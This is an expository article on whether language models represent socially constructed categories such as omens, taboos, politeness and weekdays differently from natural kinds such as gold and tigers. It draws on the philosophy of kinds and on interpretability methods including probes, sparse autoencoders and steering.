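# How neural networks represent socially constructed categories compared with natural kinds

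## Natural kinds, social kinds and what counts as representing one

A natural kind is a category whose members share properties due to causes that do not depend on what anyone thinks of the category. Gold is the standard example, and most writers also include biological species such as the tiger. A social kind is a category that exists, or has the members it has, because people collectively treat things in certain ways. Examples include money, omens, taboos and politeness. Philosophers have long disagreed about where the boundary between natural and social kinds lies and how much it matters.

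The dispute now has an empirical side. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, fluently use words for both natural and social kinds. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have built tools for finding out how a network encodes a category. They can use these tools to ask whether a model has a single internal representation of taboo or only associations with the words that tend to appear near taboos. They can ask the same about tigers, and it is not obvious that a model is more likely to have a single representation of tiger than of taboo.

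### What holds a kind together

On the strictest view, a natural kind has an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Gold fits this view well because anything made of atoms with 79 protons is gold, and nothing else is. Tigers are a poor fit because a tiger may be white, have three legs or never have hunted, and it is hard to name a visible trait that every tiger must have.

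Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defended kinds that consist of a cluster of properties. The causal structure of the world settles which properties belong to the cluster, so seeing some of them gives good reason to expect the rest. Someone who sees a tiger's stripes can infer that it has teeth, because descent and development keep producing the two together. People discover the definition of such a kind, and they can get it wrong for centuries while still using the word to refer to the right thing. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts them with "round and green things", an arbitrary grouping that includes Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. Knowing that an object belongs to this grouping gives no reason to expect it to have any other property.

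The usual starting point for social kinds is John Searle's account of collective acceptance. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people accept it as money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function and gives its general form as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a crow on a roof is a bird whatever anyone thinks, but it counts as an omen among people who read crows as signs. Searle also allows for cases with no standing rule, as when a group makes Sally the boss by deciding nothing important until she arrives. Much of politeness seems closer to this case than to money.

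Social kinds differ in how much they depend on people's attitudes. *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) asks whether people must have attitudes towards the kind itself, and whether they must have them towards each instance. An economy can be in recession before anybody has the concept, so recession requires neither attitude. Money requires only the attitude towards the kind, since a ten-dollar bill that drops from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards is still a ten-dollar bill. Being a prime minister requires both. Omen, taboo and politeness are all social, but they differ under this scheme. Taboo resembles money, because a person can break one without anybody noticing. An omen arguably needs somebody to read it. People were presumably polite to each other before any language had a word for politeness, which would put politeness nearer to recession.

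Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, defines some social categories, including race and gender, by the social positions people occupy. Her less charged example is being tardy at school. The district's rule counted pupils as tardy if they arrived after the 8:25 bell. In her son's classroom, nobody was ever tardy on a Wednesday, because the teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period. Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept "manifest" and the one people actually practise "operative". This distinction complicates the search for a single concept of taboo in a network, because the rule people state may differ from the rule they enforce. If they do differ, a detector that tracks one will look faulty when tested against labels based on the other.

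Unlike gold, people react to the names that others give them. Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, and his essay *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, traces it through the diagnosis of multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began making the diagnosis around 1970. At first, patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the mean number was 17, and the new symptoms had in turn changed the diagnosis. Hacking calls such kinds moving targets. A representation that fits the category in texts from 1972 may fit it poorly in texts from 1985.

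Hacking had argued that this feedback makes it wrong to treat socially defined kinds as natural ones. Boyd's paper replies that causal structure also fixes the properties of any social kind that is truly useful in explanation. The Open Encyclopedia gives an example that supports Boyd. Convention alone makes a man married, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Khalidi mostly agrees with Boyd and excludes only the most conventional kinds, such as permanent resident, whose properties are linked by rules and not by causes. *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility* (2019) likewise objects that many successful scientific classifications depend on human thought and action.

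If Boyd is right, the fact that a kind is social is not by itself a reason to expect a network to represent it in fragments. A network that learns from correlations could find a rich cluster of properties behind "married" as well as behind "tiger". The narrower definition of natural kinds, which excludes kinds that depend on people's attitudes, is still the useful one for comparing gold with taboo, though it doesn't imply that taboos are less real.

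### Three contrasts that studies run together

If a network encodes gold and taboo differently, there are at least three possible explanations. Taboo, unlike gold, depends on human attitudes. Gold is concrete, meaning that people can see and touch it. Calling an act taboo also partly evaluates it, while calling a ring gold only describes it. Khalidi notes that philosophers have drawn the boundary between natural and social kinds differently, some by dependence on attitudes, some by Hacking's feedback and some by evaluative content.

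The three contrasts come apart, and every combination has examples:

| | Describes only | Also evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, visible | gold, tiger | wound |
| Natural, not visible | magnetism | pain |
| Social, visible | banknote | weed |
| Social, not visible | money in a bank account | taboo, politeness |

Money is a social category but not a moral one, and Searle points out that most money has no physical existence beyond bank records. Pain occurs even in animals that have no beliefs about it, yet nobody can see another creature's pain. A weed is visible and belongs to a natural species, but it counts as a weed because someone doesn't want it there.

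Haslanger's *Theorizing with a purpose* gives an example similar to the weed. A town commission reserves part of a dog park for "little dogs" and sets the limit at 20 pounds. Each dog's weight is a physical fact, so human interests determine only where the line goes. Some cells of the table are debatable, and "omen" does not fit neatly into any of them, because an omen can be visible, as a comet is, and can be good or bad. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for words like "polite", which both describe and evaluate.

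Each of these contrasts can produce a result that could be mistaken for a finding about social kinds. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes the match between human and model representations to an implicit effect of concreteness, so a study that compares tigers with taboos may mostly be measuring concreteness. Word lists add another bias. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), 87.1 per cent of natural kinds survived when the vocabulary came from a large collection of human word associations, against 62.1 per cent of artifacts. Rarity does not explain the gap, which was 26.4 points among the rarest words. Artifacts are not generally social kinds (a chair holds people up by its structure), but anyone who draws names of social kinds from the same list should check for a similar loss.

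### Looking inside a network

A network processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space, and an activation's score is how far it lies along that arrow. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace some of the appeal of this picture to early language models in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender.

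A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, it can learn to tell whether an activation came from a passage about tigers or one about other animals. A contrast vector is the mean activation on examples of a concept minus the mean on examples of a chosen opposite. It is cruder than a probe but often works nearly as well. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the dictionary entries, called latents, to see what each responds to.

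Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations as it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the best-known demonstration, researchers turned up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version, that all features work this way, is false as stated, since Lee and colleagues list several exceptions. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to deny but also hard to falsify. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", and *Understanding Unreliability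 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that a feature's direction can shift between layers or languages.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact feature. In one of their cases, a network learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The network had encoded the board, but not in the categories the researchers first tried. A failed probe for taboo might likewise mean that the network uses different categories, perhaps based on who would be offended.

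The survey also reports that researchers found linear representations in two language models for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but found none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Frequency alone may therefore determine whether a category seems to have a direction. If a study compared a common animal with a rare custom, a difference caused by word frequency could look like a difference between natural and social kinds.

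### Concepts without a unit of their own

The linear representation hypothesis treats a concept as a direction, which usually spans many neurons rather than one. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that people tend to conflate the claim that networks learn human concepts with the claim that they store each concept in a single unit. On Freiesleben's account, a part of a network must meet two conditions to represent a concept. It must become active when instances of the concept appear (coactivation), and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role).

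There is some evidence that networks learn human concepts, but it is mixed. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained image classifier for new tasks, which would work poorly if the classifier had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. Shifting activations along a vector for "red" changes whether a classifier labels an image a fire engine. But adding noise too faint for humans to see can make some classifiers label a panda as a gibbon, so they must rely at least partly on features that people do not use. Freiesleben guesses that there are more useful nonhuman concepts of this kind than human ones.

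The evidence for single units is much weaker. The main method, network dissection, compares the region of an image where a unit responds with the region that people have marked as an object such as an airplane. Even in the best examples, the regions overlapped by no more than 30 per cent, and the researchers counted an overlap of 4 per cent or more as a match. In the network that did best, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched 37 units. Removing units cut accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. When other researchers discouraged units from specialising in a class during training, performance sometimes improved.

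Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers studied up to 2023, and a language model may differ. The argument still sets a sensible standard. Failing to find a taboo neuron is very weak evidence about whether a network represents taboos. Finding one that activates near taboos is only slightly better evidence until someone tests the effect of removing it.

### One representation or a bundle of cues

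The unified hypothesis is that a network has one direction or low-dimensional region, such as the circle for weekdays, that responds to a category across varied instances and affects behaviour accordingly. The bundle hypothesis is that the network responds only to surface correlates, which are words, phrases or topics that often accompany the category in text but don't make anything a member of it. These might be "forbidden", "unclean" and "the elders" for taboo, or "jungle" and "zoo" for tiger.

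The usual methods define a concept by its examples, so it is easy to mistake a bundle of correlated features for a concept. Freiesleben describes a vector meant to represent "basketball" that comes from a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so the vector may represent orange instead. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in steering, where factors that occur together with the concept in a finite set of examples can contaminate the steering direction. The problem also affects natural kinds, as with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

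With social kinds, however, it is harder to separate the category from its surface correlates. "Zoo" is plainly no part of being a tiger, but "please" may be part of what politeness is. On Searle's formula, saying "please" counts as polite in certain contexts, so the cue and the category partly coincide. "Would you please shut up" contains the word but is not polite. The bundle hypothesis therefore predicts failure mainly where the cue and the context conflict, and a set of ordinary polite and rude sentences will contain few such cases.

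Four tests help to tell the hypotheses apart. The most direct is to remove the cues by rewriting passages about taboos without "taboo", "forbidden" and related words, then check whether the representation still responds. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, did something similar with short definitions that 125 people wrote for a set of concepts. A network that turns whole sentences into vectors still grouped the definitions by concept and by domain after the researchers had excluded the target word. This is encouraging, but excluding the word removes only the most obvious cue. A definition of "tiger" can still contain "stripes" and "big cat".

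A representation of a category should also cover instances that look unlike each other. Speaking a dead person's name and eating pork are each taboo in some societies, but descriptions of them share almost no vocabulary. Gold can appear as ore, a wedding ring or the symbol Au. A demanding way to test this is to train a probe on some of these instances and evaluate it on the others.

Another test is whether a representation carries over to other languages. If one built from English examples also responds to Japanese passages, it cannot rest on English words alone. Failure to carry over means different things for natural and social kinds. Gold is the same substance in every language, so a gold direction that works only in English is suspect. But what is polite in Japanese may not be polite in Dutch, so a politeness direction that fails to carry over might reflect only English cues, or the network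 might have correctly learned two different categories.

Last, the representation should affect behaviour, which is Freiesleben's functional role. If researchers remove a supposed taboo direction and the model still classifies exactly the same acts as taboo, the model was not using that direction.

A bundle of cues can pass any one of these tests. For example, a long enough list of cues will cover instances that look unlike each other. Passing all four is much better evidence, though even then the researcher may have found the wrong concept. If every taboo passage describes something people condemn and every comparison passage describes something harmless, a direction that represents only disapproval could pass all four tests. The comparison set therefore needs acts that are bad but not taboo, such as parking across a neighbour's drive, so the three contrasts matter in practice when choosing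 examples.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have matched natural and social kinds on frequency and concreteness and then compared them inside one network. Durstewitz and Buehler come closest to this comparison. They think it plausible that people share their understanding of natural kinds more widely, because shared physical objects keep it stable, while social concepts depend on convention and can diverge more. But they use the network only to measure how far people differ from one another. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from work on one category at a time or on contrasts, such as concrete against abstract, that only partly coincide with natural against social.

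## What text tells a model about each sort of category

A language model learns about tigers and omens from the same text, most of it written by people. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings to make the actual next word more probable. Over a very large amount of text, words that appear in similar contexts come to have similar representations. Many of the same words follow "tiger" and "leopard", so a network that computes similar activations for the two can predict what follows each without learning two separate lists.

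For simple models the link is exact. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word a single vector, called its embedding, and learns only from which words occur near which. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table with one row and one column for each word. The entry for words i and j is approximately

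log [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) × P(j) ) ]

where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs at all. The entry is zero if the words meet only as often as chance would bring them together, and positive if they meet more often. The learned vectors encode the strongest patterns in this table, so two words with similar rows get similar vectors even if they never share a sentence.

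Members of a natural kind have similar rows because they share properties that writers describe. Passages about different tigers keep mentioning stripes, claws and prey. Omens such as an owl on the roof, a broken mirror and a comet are alike only in what people say and do about them. People call them unlucky, cross themselves and wait for somebody to die. Text records these responses too, arguably better than it records the properties of tigers. On Searle's account, something is an omen because people treat it as one, so some sentences in the training text are part of that practice, whereas sentences about tigers are only evidence about them.

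### Owls and mirrors

A toy example shows how such a category can be present in text and still be hard to find. Suppose that, for every ten appearances of "owl" or "mirror", someone counts how often three expressions occur nearby:

| | feathers | glass | bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl, all text | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| mirror, all text | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| owl, passages about portents | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| mirror, passages about portents | 0 | 1 | 6 |

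Researchers usually compare two such rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the rows point in the same direction and 0 when no entry is nonzero in both. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. Over all text, owl and mirror score 4/68, or 0.06. A sparrow with counts of (9, 0, 0) would score 0.97 against the owl. In passages about portents, owl and mirror score 36/37, which is also 0.97.

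A social kind can be clear in context even if it doesn't show up in averages over all text. Someone who looked only at those averages would conclude that an owl is a bird, a mirror is glassware and there is no category of omens. Context matters because a modern language model, unlike word2vec, computes a new activation each time a word appears, using the words before it. The month of May is a real example. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they plotted the months from one set of word embeddings, presumably because "may" is usually a verb. When a prompt makes clear which "May" is meant, the arrangement of the months in a large language model becomes more orderly from layer to layer.

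The toy example also has a weakness, because the resemblance between the two portent rows depends entirely on one phrase. If we delete the "bad luck" column, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity drops from 0.97 to 0, as the bundle hypothesis would predict. Real text has many more columns, such as "foretold", "shuddered" and "touched wood", and the category's robustness depends on how many of them vary with it. The same is true of tigers, though it is easier to believe that the tiger category would survive the loss of several columns.

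### How a category gets a direction

Similar vectors are not enough to give a network a single direction for being an omen. The step from an ordinary owl to an ominous owl must be roughly parallel to the step from an ordinary mirror to an ominous one. If we take the all-text rows as ordinary use, the steps in the toy example are (−7, 0, 4) and (0, −7, 4), with a cosine of only 0.25. The bad-luck value rises equally in both, but the feathers value falls in the owl step and the glass value falls in the mirror step.

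Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this cosine "abstraction" and work out exactly how it changes during training in a very simple case. Each example is either a square or a circle, and either red or blue. They measure the direction from circle to square separately for the red examples and the blue ones. The abstraction of shape, α, is the cosine between these two directions.

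The exact solution needs strong assumptions. The network is linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds. Its output layer is always the best possible one for the current state of the layer beneath, as if it learned infinitely faster. And the data are symmetrical, in that swapping squares with circles throughout, or red with blue, leaves the pattern of similarities between examples unchanged. With one hidden layer, training then ends at

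α = (1 − √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>)) / (1 + √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>))

Here ν<sub>x</sub> is the strength of the part of the inputs' shape difference that changes with colour, divided by the strength of the part that stays the same. ν<sub>y</sub> is the same ratio for the outputs that the network is learning to produce. α is 0.6 when both ratios are 0.25 and 1 when either is zero, so perfectly consistent outputs can make up for inconsistent inputs.

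This is encouraging when applied loosely to omens. Owls and mirrors are very different inputs, but if people react to both in the same way, the words to be predicted are consistent, and training should align the two steps. If a community interprets birds in one way and broken objects in another, the directions should stay different. The formula does not depend on whether the category exists independently of what people think.

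This is open to doubt, though. Yang and colleagues point out that next-word prediction has noisy targets, because many different words could come next, so ν<sub>y</sub> may be well above zero. They also extend the theory to networks with ReLU units, which are common nonlinear components that pass positive numbers on and set negative ones to zero. In those networks the final α depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs. That would favour tigers, which resemble each other in the input, over omens, which are alike mostly in the reaction to them.

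Experiments support some of the theory outside the simple case. When the researchers varied the depth and starting weights of small image classifiers, the classifiers behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that nonlinear components weaken abstraction. When the researchers removed one from Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, abstraction rose for all 18 word relations they tested. Probes transferred to new cases at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. No one has an exact solution for a deep nonlinear network with thousands of overlapping concepts, such as a language model.

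### Conventions with tidy geometry

Language models can represent a category neatly even when it rests on convention alone, as the days of the week do. No astronomical cycle lasts seven days, and Tuesday is Tuesday only because everyone agrees that it is. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months arranged in circles, in calendar order, inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models. They took sparse autoencoders, either newly trained or already available, grouped the dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, and examined the shape each group formed.

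They then gave the models problems such as naming the day two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, solved 29 and 143. Moving the activation to a different point on the circle in an early layer shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but evidently made no good use of them, since it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about what guessing would give.

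Karkada and colleagues later explained where the circles come from. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so January and March meet about as often as June and August, allowing for how common each word is. In the table of co-occurrences for the twelve months, each row is therefore the row above it shifted one place along. The strongest patterns in any table of this form are waves, which come in sine and cosine pairs. For the months, the strongest pair completes one cycle a year, which gives month number m the coordinates

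( cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12) )

and these are points on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions.

The circle also remains after the kind of deletion that ruined the toy example. The researchers built a table from English Wikipedia, removed every co-occurrence of one month with another, and still recovered the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words vary with the seasons, such as "ski", which often appears near December, and "beach", which often appears near August. A handful of seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

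A category has robust support in text when much of the vocabulary varies with it. For months, some of that support comes from nature, since the seasons would exist without a calendar. For weekdays, it would have to come from human habits, such as office work, church services and taking weekends off. Omens and taboos would also need support from similar habits, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the vocabulary varies with either.

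*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries. If a symmetry leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, it determines the shape of their embeddings. A repeating cycle gives a circle, and the theory also reproduces a sphere that researchers had found in language models for the names of celestial objects. The same theorem covers the order of the weekdays, which is a convention, and the positions of the stars, which are not, because it depends on the regularity of the text.

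The theorem is about word embeddings, and larger nonlinear networks may behave differently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), small networks learned from artificial data in which the correlations formed a figure of eight or a sphere. Linear and nonlinear networks with two or three internal dimensions found similar patterns, but with more dimensions, such as eight, their solutions differed.

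In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the month six months after August. The model represents months on a circle, but it finds the answer by adding six to August's number, eight, and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving round the circle. It does the addition with the same base-10 mechanism that it uses for other sums. This suggests that, at least in this model, the circle plays a smaller part in the calculation than Engels and colleagues had thought.

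Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found shifts, but of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. Steering the model halfway to the next day along the circle changed its predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

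They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. This fits the convention fairly well, because Tuesday ends at midnight by rule rather than blending gradually into Wednesday. Politeness has no such rule, so its representation need not be discrete in the same way.

In the paper's 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday had a spread of about 70 per cent of the distance between neighbouring days. The researchers then swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The spread fell by nearly two-thirds and seven clean clusters appeared, because most of the spread had come from the surrounding passage, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. A study of taboo could use the same method by keeping a passage fixed and changing only the act it describes.

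### What people list and what models list

Tidy geometry in a model's representations shows that the model can learn a conventional category from text, but not that its version of the category resembles a person's. Weekdays are an easy case because there is little to know about Tuesday beyond its place in the week and what people do on it. There is more to know about an abstract concept such as justice.

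Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. They gave 293 nouns to 21 language models, asked for four properties of each, and ran every model ten times. Another language model sorted the properties into four categories: sensation and movement, emotion and other inner states, social matters, and mere verbal association. For each category, the researchers correlated the model's share of properties with people's share across the nouns, and averaged the four correlations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match.

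The best model reached about 0.38. The researchers estimate that two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97. That figure compares group averages, so a single person would presumably score well below it, but the gap is still very large. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. A second experiment with 235 other abstract words and different categories gave nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

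The same 21 models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each noun relates to emotion, morality, colour or sound. The best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. The choice of nouns doesn't explain the difference between the tasks, because on the 93 nouns common to both, models reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating but only 32 per cent when listing. The models can evidently rate how emotional a word is when asked, but this has little influence on what they write about the word unprompted.

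To test whether the information is also present inside a network, the researchers used sparse autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They took 425 nouns, wrote ten sentences ending in each, cut off the final noun, and recorded which latents were active just before the model would have produced it. A latent became a candidate for a category if it was typically active for at least five nouns in that category. For most scales, the best candidate's activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, though latents for space, time and quantity had lower correlations. For some scales, the latent matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own stated ratings did.

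Choosing the best latent from a pool somewhat inflates the correlations, but chance is unlikely to produce values that high across hundreds of nouns. Steering gives some independent support. When the researchers set the best social latent to a high value in the smaller model, the share of social properties in the model's lists rose by 14.7 per cent. Doing the same with the inner-state latent raised the share of inner-state properties by 9.4 per cent, and the latents for sensation and movement had effects of about 5 per cent. These effects do not close the gap, and the researchers treat them as a check on the latents. Some latents also responded to words outside their category, so they are not clean representations of "social" or "emotional".

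The study has other limits. Both Gemma models come from one family, and a network may hold information even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Using a language model to sort the properties could have introduced bias, but when two of the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average score changed by only about 0.01. Models not yet trained to be assistants were moderately closer to people, so text alone may not account for the whole gap. Most importantly for natural and social kinds, the main results cover only abstract nouns, so they can't show whether the same models would do better with words like "tiger".

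### Sensation, concreteness and disagreement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words, including concrete ones, with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all old models by late 2026. The models came closest to people on non-sensory scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. They did worse on the senses and worst on movement, such as how much people experience something through their hands or feet. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no credible sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

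The study found differences between scales but no credible overall effect of whether a word was concrete or abstract, so it does not show that models understand justice better than flowers. A model may predict well how pleasant people find a flower but poorly how much they experience it by smell. It may likewise predict that people fear tigers but do poorly at predicting how they experience one through the body. Training can narrow this gap. Models trained on images as well as text did better on visual scales, and *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved a model's performance.

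A brain study appears to point the other way. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) used brain scans of seven people listening to stories. They predicted the brain activity in two ways, from the activations of LLaMA2-7B and from scores for how much each word involved properties such as "face", "music" or "pleasant". The ten most concrete properties shared more predictive power with the language model than the ten most abstract ones did, both across the whole brain and in three of the four language regions examined.

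The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues tested what models state, while Kolling and Toneva tested what models' activations contain. The Gemma latents suggest that activations can hold sensory information missing from a model's stated ratings. There is also a simpler explanation. Both the concrete and abstract properties predicted some brain activity that the language model did not, and the amount did not differ reliably between the two sets. Kolling and Toneva's finding may therefore mean mainly that concrete properties predict brain activity better than abstract ones, regardless of the model. The finding comes from one older model and seven listeners, and it does not compare natural with social kinds, since the concrete list includes "human".

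Concreteness is also only weakly related to how far people agree about a concept. A follow-up to the work on definitions by Durstewitz and Buehler used free associations, in which people give the first three words that a cue brings to mind. Across 7,619 concepts, people's associations were more alike for concrete words, but the correlation was only 0.166 after allowing for words with several meanings. Concreteness therefore accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how widely people share a concept. The study raises the question of whether people share natural kinds more than social ones but does not test it.

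One study compares people with a model on 25 sensitive concepts, including addiction, gender and suicide. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its associations 20 times for each concept. For 22 of the concepts, its answers were on average closer to any given person's than people's answers were to each other, as one would expect of answers near the middle of the human range. But human responses varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. Some narrowing was inevitable because the 20 runs came from one model rather than 20 people, and the study used only that model and a single prompt. Still, where people disagree about what a social category covers, a model can give consistent, typical answers that conceal the disagreement. A researcher who finds a single direction behind such answers may have found an average that few people hold.

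## Finding a direction for a value or a norm

Nearly every method for finding a concept's direction starts from a set of examples, so whoever picks the examples partly decides what the direction represents. The choice hardly matters for stripes, because people agree about which things are striped, but they agree less about which acts are courageous or taboo.

### Stripes, zebras and chief executives

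An early version of the method came from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier relied on stripes when it labelled a photograph "zebra", although nobody had trained it to label stripes. They ran photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Some of their experiments needed only about 30 pictures.

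The vector alone does not show that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. For that, the researchers calculated how fast the zebra score would change if the activation moved a little way along the vector:

S(x) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [ g(a(x) + εv) − g(a(x)) ] / ε = ∇g(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the activation that photograph x produces, g is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, and v is the stripes vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇g lists how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the activation. If S(x) is positive, moving the activation slightly towards stripes would raise the zebra score. The overall score for stripes is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x), regardless of the size of the effect, so it is 0.9 if S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 photographs.

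Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its overall score differed reliably from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless vectors, but it can't detect a vector that consistently represents the wrong concept.

One of their examples shows the risk for social kinds. They built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which do not make anyone a chief executive. The example slightly overstates the problem, since every picture was of stripes and pinstripes were the best match available. Still, a photograph shows an executive's suit but not the board's decision to appoint the person wearing it, which text can at least describe.

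### The same steps in a language model

With language models, researchers often skip the classifier and use a contrast vector. For a set P of texts that express the concept and a set N that do not, the formula is

v = (mean of a(x) over P) − (mean of a(x) over N)

A new text x gets the score a(x) · v / |v|, which measures how far its activation lies along the vector v. Steering replaces each activation a with a + αv, where α sets the strength. A probe works similarly but learns a direction w and a constant b from the labelled examples, so that w · a + b predicts the label.

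AUROC, a common measure of how well such scores work, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

A contrast vector includes every average difference between the two sets, as with the basketball vector that may represent orange. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as common sources of contamination.

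Some theory supports the use of straight lines. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a language model's activations are roughly a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. One assumption is that these concepts can be identified from the text with near certainty, which is easier to accept for a concept like gold than for one like politeness.

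### Ten values in six models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten values in six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from activations.

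The explanations used to train the probes were abstract, such as one that described patriotism as a matter of shared identity and purpose. The probes also responded to stories about concrete events, such as children finding a diary in an attic and spending hours deciphering it. In all six models, stories about a value scored higher on that value's probe than on the probes for other values. The same was true of passages in which a model discussed a decision. The paper charts these differences but doesn't give the numbers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the stories, and their ratings largely agreed with the probes' scores.

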